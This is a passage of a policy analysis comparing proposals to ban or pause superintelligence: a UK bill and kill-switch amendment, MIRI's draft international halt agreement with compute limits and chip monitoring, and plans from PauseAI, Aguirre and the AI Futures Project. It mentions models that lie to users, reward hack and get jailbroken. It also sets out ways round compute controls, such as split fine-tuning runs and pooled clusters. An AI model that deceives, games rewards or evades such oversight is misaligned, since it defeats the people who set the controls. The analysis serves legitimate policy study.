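Nobody commits an offence under the bill "solely by reason of activities carried out wholly outside the United Kingdom". Meta could therefore train a model in the United States and publish it on an American website without committing an offence, even if thousands of people in Britain downloaded the weights. The bill would still cover what those people did with the model in Britain, so a company in Leeds could be prosecuted for fine-tuning it to hack without human help.

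The exemption is narrower than it first appears, because an activity counts as British if a substantial part of its technical, computational, operational or organisational steps takes place in Britain. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, might therefore fall under the bill even if it trained a model in a foreign data centre, since managers in London could have planned and approved the work. To decide who controlled a project, a court could look at who funded it and who had the power to stop it.

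Much of the AI that people use in Britain comes from elsewhere. Baroness Berger, a Labour peer who leads ControlAI's campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed that the country was "completely reliant on American and Chinese AI models" (*Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, 2026). The bill relies on diplomacy to deal with foreign models. The government would have to seek a worldwide ban, hold or co-host at least two ministerial meetings a year, and prepare for a superintelligence built in another country.

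### The campaign in Parliament

ControlAI's British campaign passed 100 supporters in December 2025, including MPs, peers and members of the devolved legislatures. California Insider listed Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister, and Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary, among them. By July 2026 the campaign had more than 125 supporters, according to Ahmed.

Peers put forward the bill's main ideas months before Sobel introduced it. In a Lords debate on 8 January 2026, one peer urged the government to prevent the development of superintelligence on British soil and to seek an international prohibition (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Three weeks later Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, with ControlAI's support, asked ministers whether they would propose an international moratorium. He pointed to the Warnock committee, which recommended a 14-day limit on research with human embryos when scientists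 could keep them alive for only two days. He argued that the country could agree a rule before it was needed and gain an advantage by doing so.

Several peers backed him, but others thought a moratorium impractical. Baroness Neville-Jones called it highly desirable but impossible while Donald Trump was president, according to Parallel Parliament's record of the debate. Lord Tarassenko considered it unenforceable and suggested giving the AI Security Institute, which tests models under voluntary agreements with companies, a legal right to examine them. Lord Markham objected that a one-sided moratorium would restrict Britain while North Korea or al-Qaeda carried on. He believed superintelligence would take fewer resources to build than a nuclear weapon and be easier to hide.

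Lord Markham's objection also applies to the later bill, because its domestic ban would begin three months after it became law, whether or not other countries had agreed to anything. His point about hiding is more convincing for fine-tuning and running open-weight models than for the largest training runs, which need big data centres.

Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replying for the government, did not commit to a moratorium. She said existing regulators would deal with most AI at the point of use, and that the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models. Lord Clement-Jones had argued earlier in the debate that rules on use would fail against superintelligence, because nobody could control such a system once it existed. He also listed licensing among ControlAI's proposals, so the group was still associated with licensing a few months before it wrote a bill that did not include it.

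### The kill-switch amendment

Before introducing the bill, Sobel tried to amend the government-backed Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to add emergency powers. ControlAI worked with him on the amendment, according to its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Eleven other MPs sponsored the amendment, including Conservatives, an independent and a member of Plaid Cymru.

The amendment, on the UK Parliament's page *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, would let ministers acquire the power to shut down data centres or the AI systems running in them. They could use it only if AI had helped to compromise an important computer network and this had created a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days, and the High Court could cancel the order. The word "superintelligence" appears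 only in a list of subjects for a report every six months, and the shutdown power doesn't depend on it, although ControlAI suggested that the amendment could put a definition of superintelligence into law for the first time.

A shutdown would stop an open-weight model in the affected data centre but leave every other copy running. The power would therefore be most useful against a service that depended on a few large British sites, or against an attack coming from one of them.

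Sobel argued for his amendment in the Commons on 16 June 2026 but did not ask for a vote. According to Hansard (2026), the official record, the minister replied that the cyber bill already allowed the government to direct regulated organisations when a threat to their networks endangered national security. The government could, for instance, order one to stop using an AI model and isolate it. That would protect a hospital or power company from a dangerous open-weight model on its own network, but it would not apply to private users. The Commons passed the bill that day without the amendment. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) shows that by late August the bill was awaiting detailed scrutiny in the Lords.

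### The government's response to the bill

The government takes the possibility of superintelligence seriously but has not accepted that Parliament should ban it. In December 2025 Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, said in a written answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" but that the country needed to be prepared. The campaign hoped for more from Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in 2026 and gave his AI minister a place at cabinet meetings. In July Sobel called for AI safety to be part of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

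The government declined to support the bill on the day Sobel introduced it. It did not consider a ban the "right approach", though it was exploring narrower measures against risks to national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). More than 70 MPs and peers then wrote to Burnham asking him to back the bill, and the government refused again, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

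Sobel is also pursuing broader legislation through the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which he chairs. On 14 September the committee called for a new AI law and a single regulator in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). Its proposal covers the whole life of an AI system, including decisions that affect individuals, so it could attract MPs who are less worried about superintelligence. In October ministers had still not agreed how far any new rules should go, according to Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026).

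The superintelligence bill was introduced on 8 September, and no later step has been reported. Private members' bills, which come from individual MPs rather than the government, rarely become law without ministers' support because they get little parliamentary time.

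## MIRI's proposed international agreement to halt AI development

MIRI has drafted an international agreement under which the United States and China would stop the development of more capable general-purpose AI within their borders and press every other country to do the same. ControlAI's bill, by contrast, would ban superintelligence only in Britain and leave the rest of the world to diplomacy. MIRI's agreement would not let companies earn a licence to continue, because MIRI wants nobody to build a superintelligence until somebody has solved alignment.

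MIRI developed the plan in three documents in 2025. A research agenda in May compared a halt with the alternatives, a draft treaty followed in September, and MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a heavily revised agreement in November.

### The case for a halt

Developers don't write an AI system's goals into its code, and they can't reliably read them from its weights. Scher and colleagues conclude from the industry's record on easier problems that it is not on track to solve alignment in time. Users can still trick leading models into giving answers that the developers tried to block. Models also lie to users and "reward hack", exploiting a loophole in a task instead of doing it. A company can correct such faults in a chatbot, but people might get no chance to correct a system able to overpower them.

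The authors call these points general intuitions and don't claim to prove that alignment will fail. For readers who think it might succeed, they add an argument based on risk. Many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%, and the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. This is a good reason to act, but whether a halt is the right action depends on how it compares with the alternatives.

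### Four scenarios

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four ways governments might respond to advanced AI and lists about 400 research questions relevant to them.

In their preferred scenario, states first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. They later use it to impose a halt. In the "US National Project", the American government races to build superintelligence and uses it to control AI development elsewhere. "Light-Touch" continues the arrangement of 2025, with private companies in charge and little government intervention. Under "Threat of Sabotage", rival states keep one another's AI weak by threatening cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. Barnett and Scher rate the risks as follows:

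| Scenario | Loss of control of AI | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These are Barnett and Scher's judgements, and the top row describes a scenario in which the major powers have already accepted a halt. They admit that such a halt would be difficult to achieve and that the political will for it did not exist. Their main request in May 2025 was therefore only that governments build the Off Switch. They thought people worried about terrorism but not extinction could also support this.

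Open weights are one reason Light-Touch scores badly on misuse. Barnett and Scher expect that scenario to lead to the open release of highly capable models, which could help terrorists make biological weapons. They also worry that open release could make a later halt impossible. One test they suggest for a new model is whether the world could still build an Off Switch if its weights became public. They ask how a government could prevent the release of a model that failed this test, and whether a developer could train a capable model that outsiders couldn't fine-tune for dangerous tasks. The agreement MIRI published six months later doesn't answer either question.

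### From the September treaty to the November agreement

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appeared on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the September 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The treaty's drafters wrote that they were not policymakers and did not know international law well, and they called their numbers best guesses. The November agreement keeps the treaty's fifteen articles and main numbers but changes who is in charge.

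The September treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency open to every member state. Its executive council would have 15 seats, five of them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and would decide most matters by majority vote. Under Article IV, a developer could begin a medium-sized training run if the agency had not replied within 30 days, although the agency could extend that deadline. The agency would keep the details of the run confidential unless it found a violation.

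In the November version, the Executive Council initially has only two members, the United States and China, and both must agree to every decision. Inspectors from both countries must be present at the training site and approve each medium-sized run in writing. A Coalition Technical Body replaces the agency's secretariat and passes what it learns about each run to both governments. A Brazilian university planning such a run would need permission from an American and a Chinese inspector, and both governments could study its methods.

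Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement on the grounds that the United States and China lead in AI and together could persuade or pressure nearly everyone else to join. Neither could achieve much alone. If the United States stopped by itself, they estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

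### Limits on training

The agreement sets one limit for new models and a lower one for "post-training", which covers fine-tuning and any other training of an existing model.

| Size of run | Training a new model | Further training of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Free | Free |
| 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | Approval and monitoring |
| 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | Ban |
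| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban | Ban |

A developer that needs approval must hand over its training code, give the Technical Body supervised access to its data and estimate the total compute. It may use only methods on an approved list, because an unfamiliar method could be a sign of forbidden research. The Technical Body can examine the model during training and order a pause if it sees worrying abilities. It can also exempt safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even from the 10^24 limit, unless the United States or China objects.

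The upper limit is the same as in Miotti's 2023 treaty and a tenth of the licensing threshold in ControlAI's 2025 briefs. It was already slightly below the scale of near-frontier models in August 2025. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. They set the limit low to leave a margin for error and for better algorithms. Article VIII also restricts research that would make training much more efficient.

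The limit on post-training is slightly broader than MIRI seems to have intended. MIRI explains that the limit is meant for models that predate the agreement, but the definition covers any training that follows a model's initial training. A developer that used 5 × 10^23 FLOP for a new model's initial training and another 2 × 10^23 FLOP to refine it would break the rule, although the total is below 10^24 FLOP.

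### What sixteen chips can do

Under the agreement, any group of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a facility that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary*, a short May 2026 guide to the agreement, compares a group of this size to a well-funded university laboratory's cluster. It puts one H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so few hobbyists would come close to the limit. ControlAI's compute licence would begin at about six times this limit.

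The agreement gives an H100's peak speed as 990 trillion operations a second, using 16-bit numbers. If training uses half of that speed, 16 chips perform

16 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.5 ≈ 7.9 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

At that rate they reach the limits after

- 10^22 ÷ (7.9 × 10^15) ≈ 1.3 million seconds, or about two weeks;
- 10^23 ÷ (7.9 × 10^15) ≈ 13 million seconds, or nearly five months;
- 10^24 ÷ (7.9 × 10^15) ≈ 130 million seconds, or about four years.

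Scher and colleagues estimate that a developer would take one week to reach the lowest limit and two years to reach the highest. They assume the developer uses 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. The agreement counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally, so using 8-bit numbers halves the time needed to reach each limit.

The chip rule therefore makes the ban on large new models much harder to evade than the ban on heavily modifying old ones. A secret training run on 16 unmonitored H100s would take four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, and few people would wait that long, but the same chips could exceed the post-training limit in five months, or in ten weeks with 8-bit numbers. Several owners could also try to combine their chips, and fifty groups of 16 could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month if they lost no time exchanging data. This would be illegal because the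 agreement counts chips that work together over a network as a single cluster, but inspectors would have to detect it.

### Finding and watching the chips

The largest data centres come first because they could be used to break the rules fastest. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 100,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in less than three hours. Such sites are also the easiest to find, since satellites can detect the buildings, power lines and waste heat. The researchers think intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with as few as 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100.

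To find smaller clusters, governments would require owners to report them, check manufacturers' sales records and interview the technicians who build data centres. They could also buy chips from their owners, reward informants and run sting operations against smugglers. MIRI thinks smuggling has probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China, which leaves a large gap in the sales records.

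MIRI's timetable puts clusters above 10,000 H100s under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Finding the rest would take about two years. But Article V gives each country only 120 days to find all its covered clusters and move them into declared facilities, so a government acting in good faith could be in breach for more than a year and a half. A phased deadline, which the proposal mentions as an alternative, would fit MIRI's own estimates better.

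Owners would keep their chips and could continue running existing models. Inspectors would use cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work to check that nobody was training a forbidden model. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips. Chips exchange much more data during training than during inference (running a finished model), so a data centre with slow connections could run a chatbot but not train a new one. If inspectors could not verify what a cluster was doing, the owner would have to switch it off.

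Inspectors would monitor new chips at the factory. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors that go into them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to produce those processors. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. In the longer term, MIRI hopes for chips with built-in controls that allow remote monitoring, which it expects to take two to five years to develop.

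### A council with two vetoes

Because the Executive Council acts by consensus, the United States and China can each block any decision, including a finding that they have violated the agreement. A member state that suspects cheating can ask for a "challenge inspection", which requires the host country to open a site within 24 hours. The Council must approve each inspection, so the United States and China could each veto inspections on their own territory. Under the September treaty, a majority of the 15 members could have overruled either country.

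The rules are therefore weakest against the two countries most able to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues rely on those countries to watch each other instead. Each would run its own verification effort using satellites, spies and whistleblowers, and the Technical Body would have to give both everything it learned. Whistleblowers and their families would have a right to asylum. If this worked, each side would probably find out about a large secret project by the other, but would have to respond outside the Council.

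The consensus rule also makes the limits hard to loosen, since a government under pressure from its own AI industry could not raise them alone. Tightening them in an emergency is easier because the Technical Body's director could lower a threshold immediately, though the change would expire after 30 days unless the Council confirmed it.

### Enforcement against outsiders

Countries that did not join would lose access to AI chips and the machines for making them. Members could then impose sanctions or visa bans, or appeal to the UN Security Council. If a country or group still seemed to be working towards superintelligence, Article XII would allow a member to sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre.

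Scher and colleagues call force a last resort. A member would need credible evidence before using it, and would have to announce its targets and what would make it stop. It could not use the threat as an excuse to annex territory or overthrow a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate, even if they were the target. Countries outside the agreement would not have made this promise, and attacking one with nuclear weapons could start the kind of war the agreement is supposed to prevent. Scher and colleagues reply that states already use force in this way, citing the American and Israeli air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. They argue that a clear warning deters better than a vague one.

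A member country could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice but would first have to give up or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on to build nuclear weapons despite sanctions, and MIRI concedes that such a country would be hard to stop under any agreement.

### What the agreement does about weights

No article governs the publication of weights. The provisions that affect them are spread across the articles, notes and appendices.

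**Existing models** would remain available for anyone to download, share and run. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, many of them with open weights. According to the notes on Article IV, it is feasible to prevent large modifications to these models but not to stop people from using them. By contrast, Miotti's 2023 treaty would have banned possession of models above the same threshold.

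The agreement would not restrict fine-tuning that uses up to 10^22 FLOP, which is enough to train a 70-billion-parameter model on about 24 billion tokens. Stanford's $600 imitation of ChatGPT would have fallen far below this limit, as would most attempts to remove a model's safeguards. The agreement does little about this kind of misuse because its main purpose is to prevent superintelligence. Under Article II, any unauthorised training above the limits, including fine-tuning, is presumed to be an attempt to create superintelligence.

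The limits apply to each training run, and the agreement doesn't explain how to count several runs on the same model. If 12 groups improved an open model in turn, each adding 9 × 10^21 FLOP and publishing the result for the next, none would need approval, yet together they would exceed 10^23 FLOP. The Technical Body could decide to add the runs together, and Article VIII restricts research into training methods designed to evade the limits. But with open weights, the twelfth group may not know how much training the model has already had.

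**New models** trained with less than 10^22 FLOP could be published freely. For larger runs, the American or Chinese inspector could refuse approval because the developer planned to release the weights. The agreement does not restrict the grounds for refusal, but it does not instruct inspectors to refuse on this one. The Technical Body could demand a copy of the finished model and test it, but if the results were alarming, it would have explicit power only over further training. A government that wanted to stop publication would have to argue that it violated Article I, which forbids activities that "materially" advance towards superintelligence.

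The custody rules mainly protect the model's owner. Inspectors may not remove data or storage devices from a training site, and members may not access one another's models without the owner's permission. Barnett and Scher warned in May 2025 that AI companies were far from being able to stop a foreign government from stealing their weights. The November agreement recommends better security in an appendix but does not require it of developers.

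Countries outside the agreement could still download open models. MIRI suggests that members might cut non-members off from models offered through an API, but this would not affect models with public weights. Members that leave would have to show that they could no longer deploy systems "above the Agreement thresholds". Read literally, this includes open models that people in every member state may lawfully run. Removing a country's large clusters would make such models harder to run at scale, but would not remove the weights.

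The most direct reference to open-weight policy is in a list of recommended preparatory steps. One step is for the United States to work with China on standards for open weights and testing, to reduce the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The paper doesn't specify what the standards should contain.

### Why stop before a model is dangerous to run

The agreement can be this permissive about existing weights because Scher and colleagues assume that running today's models is not catastrophically dangerous. They want to halt development while that remains true. If a model could cause a catastrophe through inference alone, or do much of AI research by itself, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new models.

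Restricting inference would be much harder to enforce than restricting training. An inspector can detect training from the kind of computation a chip is doing, but detecting dangerous inference would require looking at users' requests to see what the model was working on. The chip limit would not help much either. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold three copies of a 400-billion-parameter model at one byte per parameter. An unmonitored cluster could start running a downloaded forbidden model the same day, even if it would need years to train one.

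This is the agreement's strongest implied argument against releasing more capable weights, and it matches Miotti's warning that governments would have to watch every home if dangerous models were public. But Scher and colleagues try to prevent that situation only by limiting training, and include no rule for a dangerous model trained before the agreement takes effect.

In August 2025, the authors cautiously judged that existing models were safe enough to run, writing that they did not "obviously seem capable enough" for their use to bring superintelligence much closer. They expected the agreement to work if governments adopted it immediately, but warned that new models or methods could make it inadequate. They also noted that developers were already getting more capability from computation done after training, which a training limit does not restrict. MIRI's *Summary* repeated all three training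 limits unchanged in May 2026.

### Costs and objections

Scher and colleagues concede that a halt would deprive people of benefits from more capable AI, give up America's technological lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to foreign inspectors. They also say restricting research is normally a bad idea. They argue, however, that racing to superintelligence would be worse.

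MIRI disagrees with people who would rather wait to halt development until the danger is clearer. It argues that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear, so a government that waited for proof might get it too late. By then, more chips would also be in circulation, and countries might have built secret data centres. The argument is convincing about verification, which clearly becomes harder as chips spread. It is less convincing about when to halt, because the same uncertainty would have justified a halt several years earlier and could justify one at almost any time.

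Another objection is that AI systems could soon do the alignment research, making a short pause sufficient. MIRI accepts that this might work if developers were much more careful than they are now. But a system weak enough to be safe might not be able to solve the problem, and one strong enough to solve it might itself be misaligned. MIRI doesn't think anyone should bet human survival on finding a system that is both safe and capable enough.

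Scher and colleagues also take seriously the charge that the agreement would help authoritarian governments. It would move AI infrastructure into fewer, closely watched places, and officials would interview researchers and monitor where they worked. They answer that superintelligence would concentrate power far more, since whoever controlled it, perhaps between one and ten people, might become impossible to remove. They would limit abuse through narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries. Their comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is close, but someone who thinks it is decades away would see real harm in the surveillance and only a speculative benefit. Barnett and Scher's own table rates the risk of a lasting bad regime under a halt as medium, no lower than under Light-Touch.

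Other critics might find the agreement too lenient. As long as the chips exist, a country that broke the agreement could build superintelligence quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories might delay it by a decade or more. MIRI judged the benefits of running existing models worth that risk, provided that inspectors could verify how people used the chips and governments were willing to act on violations.

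### How the halt would begin and end

MIRI doesn't expect governments to adopt the whole agreement at once. Scher and colleagues sketch a path in which the United States and China first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, such as power grids, and begin tracking chips. They then open secure lines of communication, warn each other of large training runs and exchange confidential reports on their most important systems, without sharing weights. Next they negotiate limits on training and test ways to check that both sides comply. These commitments become a formal agreement, and other countries join. MIRI thinks that a near miss, a public campaign or better-informed politicians could speed this up.

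The halt has no end date. Scher and colleagues wrote when they announced the agreement that it could last for decades. Before lifting it, governments might require an alignment field with years of proven success and broad agreement among experts that its methods would work on superintelligence. They might also require that an internationally monitored project do the development, with strong controls on misuse and proliferation. Those controls might rule out publishing the weights of a superintelligence even if people had learned to build one safely.

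## What PauseAI and other pause advocates ask for

PauseAI wants a global halt much like MIRI's, but it calls the halt temporary and sets its main training limit ten times higher, at 10^25 FLOP. Three related plans would leave more room for development. Anthony Aguirre would cap the size and speed of AI systems, the Existential Risk Observatory would pause only when official testers judged the danger unacceptable, and the AI Futures Project would let companies approach superintelligence slowly until about 2040.

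### The systems PauseAI would stop

In October 2024 PauseAI asked governments to pause the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4. In February 2025 it reworded the demand to cover "the most powerful general AI systems". Under the new wording, the pause applied to a model that met any one of three conditions:

- it had more than 10^12 (a trillion) parameters;
- its training took more than 10^25 FLOP;
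- its expected score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 academic and professional subjects, was above 86%, roughly what GPT-4 had scored.

Narrow systems, such as image recognition that helps doctors diagnose cancer, would be exempt.

The test score covers some models that the other two conditions miss. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. The model has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula (6 × active parameters × training tokens) puts its training compute at about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of PauseAI's limit. But the model scored 88.5% on MMLU, so PauseAI's rule would have forbidden its training without a guarantee of safety. This condition requires developers to predict the score before training. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield,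 Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that PauseAI acknowledges that capabilities are hard to predict and that such a condition may be hard to enforce.

An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would enforce the pause. Developers would also need its approval to deploy models and to begin training runs smaller than those paused but above a threshold, which PauseAI tentatively sets at one billion parameters. A model of that size fits on a phone. If fine-tuning counts as a training run, a hobbyist who adapted a slightly larger downloaded model would need the agency's permission. MIRI's plan exempts small fine-tuning runs, but PauseAI's doesn't.

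### A temporary pause without an end date

PauseAI originally wanted all UN member states to sign a treaty at one of the international AI summits. By February 2025, three summits had produced nothing binding, and PauseAI called for a faster process that would include the United States and China and that no single country could veto. It also said the process needed support from every country, but didn't explain how to reconcile these aims if a major power refused to sign.

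The pause would last until people knew how to build the systems safely and keep them under democratic control. PauseAI's *Core Positions*, which every national chapter must adopt, predicts that researchers very likely won't solve alignment within the next decade. By that forecast, the "temporary" pause would probably last more than ten years. PauseAI accepts that alignment may be unsolvable, in which case the pause would be permanent.

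Proof of safety would not be enough to end the pause. Under the April 2026 version of PauseAI's proposal, a sufficiently large coalition of countries could veto the deployment of a safe superhuman system over details such as its instructions or values. That could work for a model on a company's servers, but anyone who downloaded the weights could change the instructions immediately and try to change the values by fine-tuning. A coalition that cared about either would have good reason to veto an open-weight release.

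### National measures and developer liability

PauseAI urges individual countries to pause now rather than wait for the treaty. It focuses on the United States, and mentions California because nearly all the leading AI companies are there. But it doesn't expect any country to hold back for long while its competitors continue. In 2025 its volunteers lobbied American senators against a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which could have blocked a Californian pause. PauseAI later told its supporters that the Senate had removed the provision by 99 votes to 1.

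The group also proposes two laws that would slow development indirectly. One would ban training on copyrighted material, which would affect developers of both open and closed models. The other would hold developers liable for crimes committed with their AI systems.

This liability rule could deter open release more than the pause itself would, because PauseAI doesn't limit the rule to large models. The publisher of an open-weight model can't monitor its users or cut off their access, but would be liable if one of them used the model to write ransomware. PauseAI doesn't specify whether the liability would be civil or criminal, or whether the publisher would still be liable after someone else had removed the safeguards.

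PauseAI fears that somebody could eventually train a superintelligence for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on a home computer. It therefore wants governments to consider limiting improvements in computing hardware and the publication of more efficient algorithms.

### PauseAI and PauseAI US on open weights

PauseAI's ten core positions and the 2024 and 2025 versions of its proposal don't mention open weights. The most relevant rule would let a developer deploy a model only if independent testers find no dangerous capabilities, but PauseAI doesn't define deployment. If publishing weights counts as deployment, the agency would have to decide whether to test the model as the developer built it or as outsiders could modify it. Few capable models would pass if the test covered outsiders' modifications.

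Other groups also avoid the subject of open weights, as PauseAI does. By August 2026 more than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta, had signed an open letter in favour of open weights. *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), a post on the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, said that nobody had admitted to leading the opposition.

PauseAI US, founded by Holly Elmore, is a separate organisation with its own leadership and approach. In *Pause World*, Elmore also supports an international treaty to pause frontier development but is more flexible about its form. She writes that governments could implement the treaty and the pause in many ways, and that even an agreement between the United States and China alone would reduce the pressure to build recklessly. Her position would allow a treaty with or without a rule on open weights.

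### *Keep the Future Human*

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence in one system. He wants AI to remain a tool that lacks at least one of these properties or that people can reliably control.

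Aguirre's chapter *How to not build AGI* proposes that no AI output depend on more than 10^27 FLOP of computation in total, and that no system run faster than 10^20 FLOP/s. The total is a hundred times PauseAI's training limit and about 26 times the compute Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. The speed limit equals the peak speed of about 100,000 H100s. Running Llama 3.1 405B takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so at the speed limit it could produce more than 120 million tokens a second. People running their own copies would come nowhere near that. Aguirre wants to restrain huge systems that could work far faster than their operators could follow.

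Below these caps, developers would need licences for development and deployment. The requirements would range from notifying a regulator to giving numerical guarantees of safety and controllability before development started. Aguirre doesn't mention open weights in this chapter, but a regulator would block a system's release until its developer had shown it was safe. An open-weight publisher would find controllability especially hard to guarantee.

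The publisher would also face strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault, if the system was highly general, capable and autonomous. Because the liability would be "joint and several", a victim could recover the full damages from the publisher even if someone else had misused the model. A developer could avoid strict liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive. But users can turn a passive chatbot into an autonomous agent by connecting it to other software, so a publisher would be safer arguing that its model was weak than that it was passive.

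Aguirre's plan also includes a way to control models after people have downloaded them. AI chips could require a new licence after every small amount of computation, and a regulator could stop a model by withholding the next one. He says current AI chips have the hardware features needed for a first version of this. The scheme would give a government some power over an open-weight model in a large data centre, provided it could tell which model the chips were running. It would have no effect on a model small enough to run on ordinary computers without these controls.

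### The conditional AI safety treaty

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, wants governments to agree on a pause now but begin it only if the danger becomes too great. It published the idea in 2024 and a fuller paper, by Scholefield, Martin and Barten, in 2025. Developers using more than a set amount of compute would submit to audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* lists loss of control among those risks.

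The plan depends on tests that Scholefield and colleagues themselves describe as immature. A small change in a question's wording can alter a model's score, and Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations can't certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also discuss Luca Righetti, who studies AI risk and argues that a model that can't answer difficult biology questions is probably safe in that respect, but one that can might still be unable to help a beginner make a biological weapon. He therefore recommends tests whose results could clearly justify a pause, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a weapon with the model's help.

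Open release weakens even the reassuring half of Righetti's argument, as it does ControlAI's safety cases, because outsiders could fine-tune the model on biology papers. The institutes would need to try this themselves before relying on the result.

Scholefield and colleagues' summary of the treaty includes no separate rule for publishing weights. There is little point in auditing how well a developer protects its weights from theft if it intends to publish them, so the institutes would have to either exempt open developers from that part of the security audit or treat publication itself as a security risk.

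### The AI Futures Project's plan

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group whose members include former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published its plan, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. The plan is a detailed story about the future, which the group presents as a recommendation and not a forecast. In the story, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

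Companies in several countries would continue to train more capable models under the supervision of both governments. Each government could destroy the other's AI chips if the agreement broke down, but would expect to lose its own in return. Buteau explains in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that the plan permits slow progress because its authors think more powerful systems may help with alignment research.

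In Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo said companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights". The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* (2026) describes how this would work. Companies would train models in research data centres that sent nearly all their code and results to the public. The weights would stay in a database that no person could view directly. To slow theft, all outgoing public data would share a connection of about one megabyte a second. A thief using the whole connection would need more than nine days to copy Llama 3.1 405B, which takes up 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

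The group wants to protect the weights because a leak would speed up secret projects and make misuse easier. It doesn't think either would necessarily be fatal with weaker models, but expects security to become necessary once AI matches top human experts. Outsiders could rent computing power in the research centres and experiment on unfinished models there. This would preserve some of the scientific value of open weights without letting anyone take a copy away.

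The plan also bans new advanced open-weight models. Older open models would have to be on an approved list to run in the plan's "inference data centres", which would serve most users.

In August 2026 AI Futures Project added proposals that the United States could adopt alone. One option in its *How to pace the US frontier* would require frontier companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to run models for outside customers and 25% for safety research, most of which they would publish. That would leave little for making models more capable. The group doesn't mention open weights here, but the rule would disadvantage open-weight developers. People who download a model run it on their own chips, so their use wouldn't count towards the developer's 70%. The developer would have to find paying customers for its own servers or leave much of its hardware idle.

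### Pausing now or waiting

PauseAI wants a pause now because it thinks superintelligence could arrive within a decade and doesn't trust tests to give enough warning. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* (2024) notes that many people consider an immediate global pause politically unpalatable. Members of the AI Futures Project all favour a strong slowdown once companies would rather dismiss all their human programmers than give up AI, a point they expect between 2027 and 2030. Some of them would start slowing down immediately, while others see little or no benefit in that.

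Governments would probably agree more readily to a conditional pause, since they would give up less at first. But waiting is riskier with open-weight models, because a pause can't recall a dangerous model that its developer has already published. A conditional treaty therefore needs a rule on releasing weights that applies before the pause begins.

Open release would also make it harder for one country to pause alone. The AI Futures Project estimates that America leads China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. It reasons that a halt would also slow Chinese developers, who learn much from American models and algorithms. If American companies kept publishing weights during the pause, they would shorten that extra time.

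### Restricting how people run models

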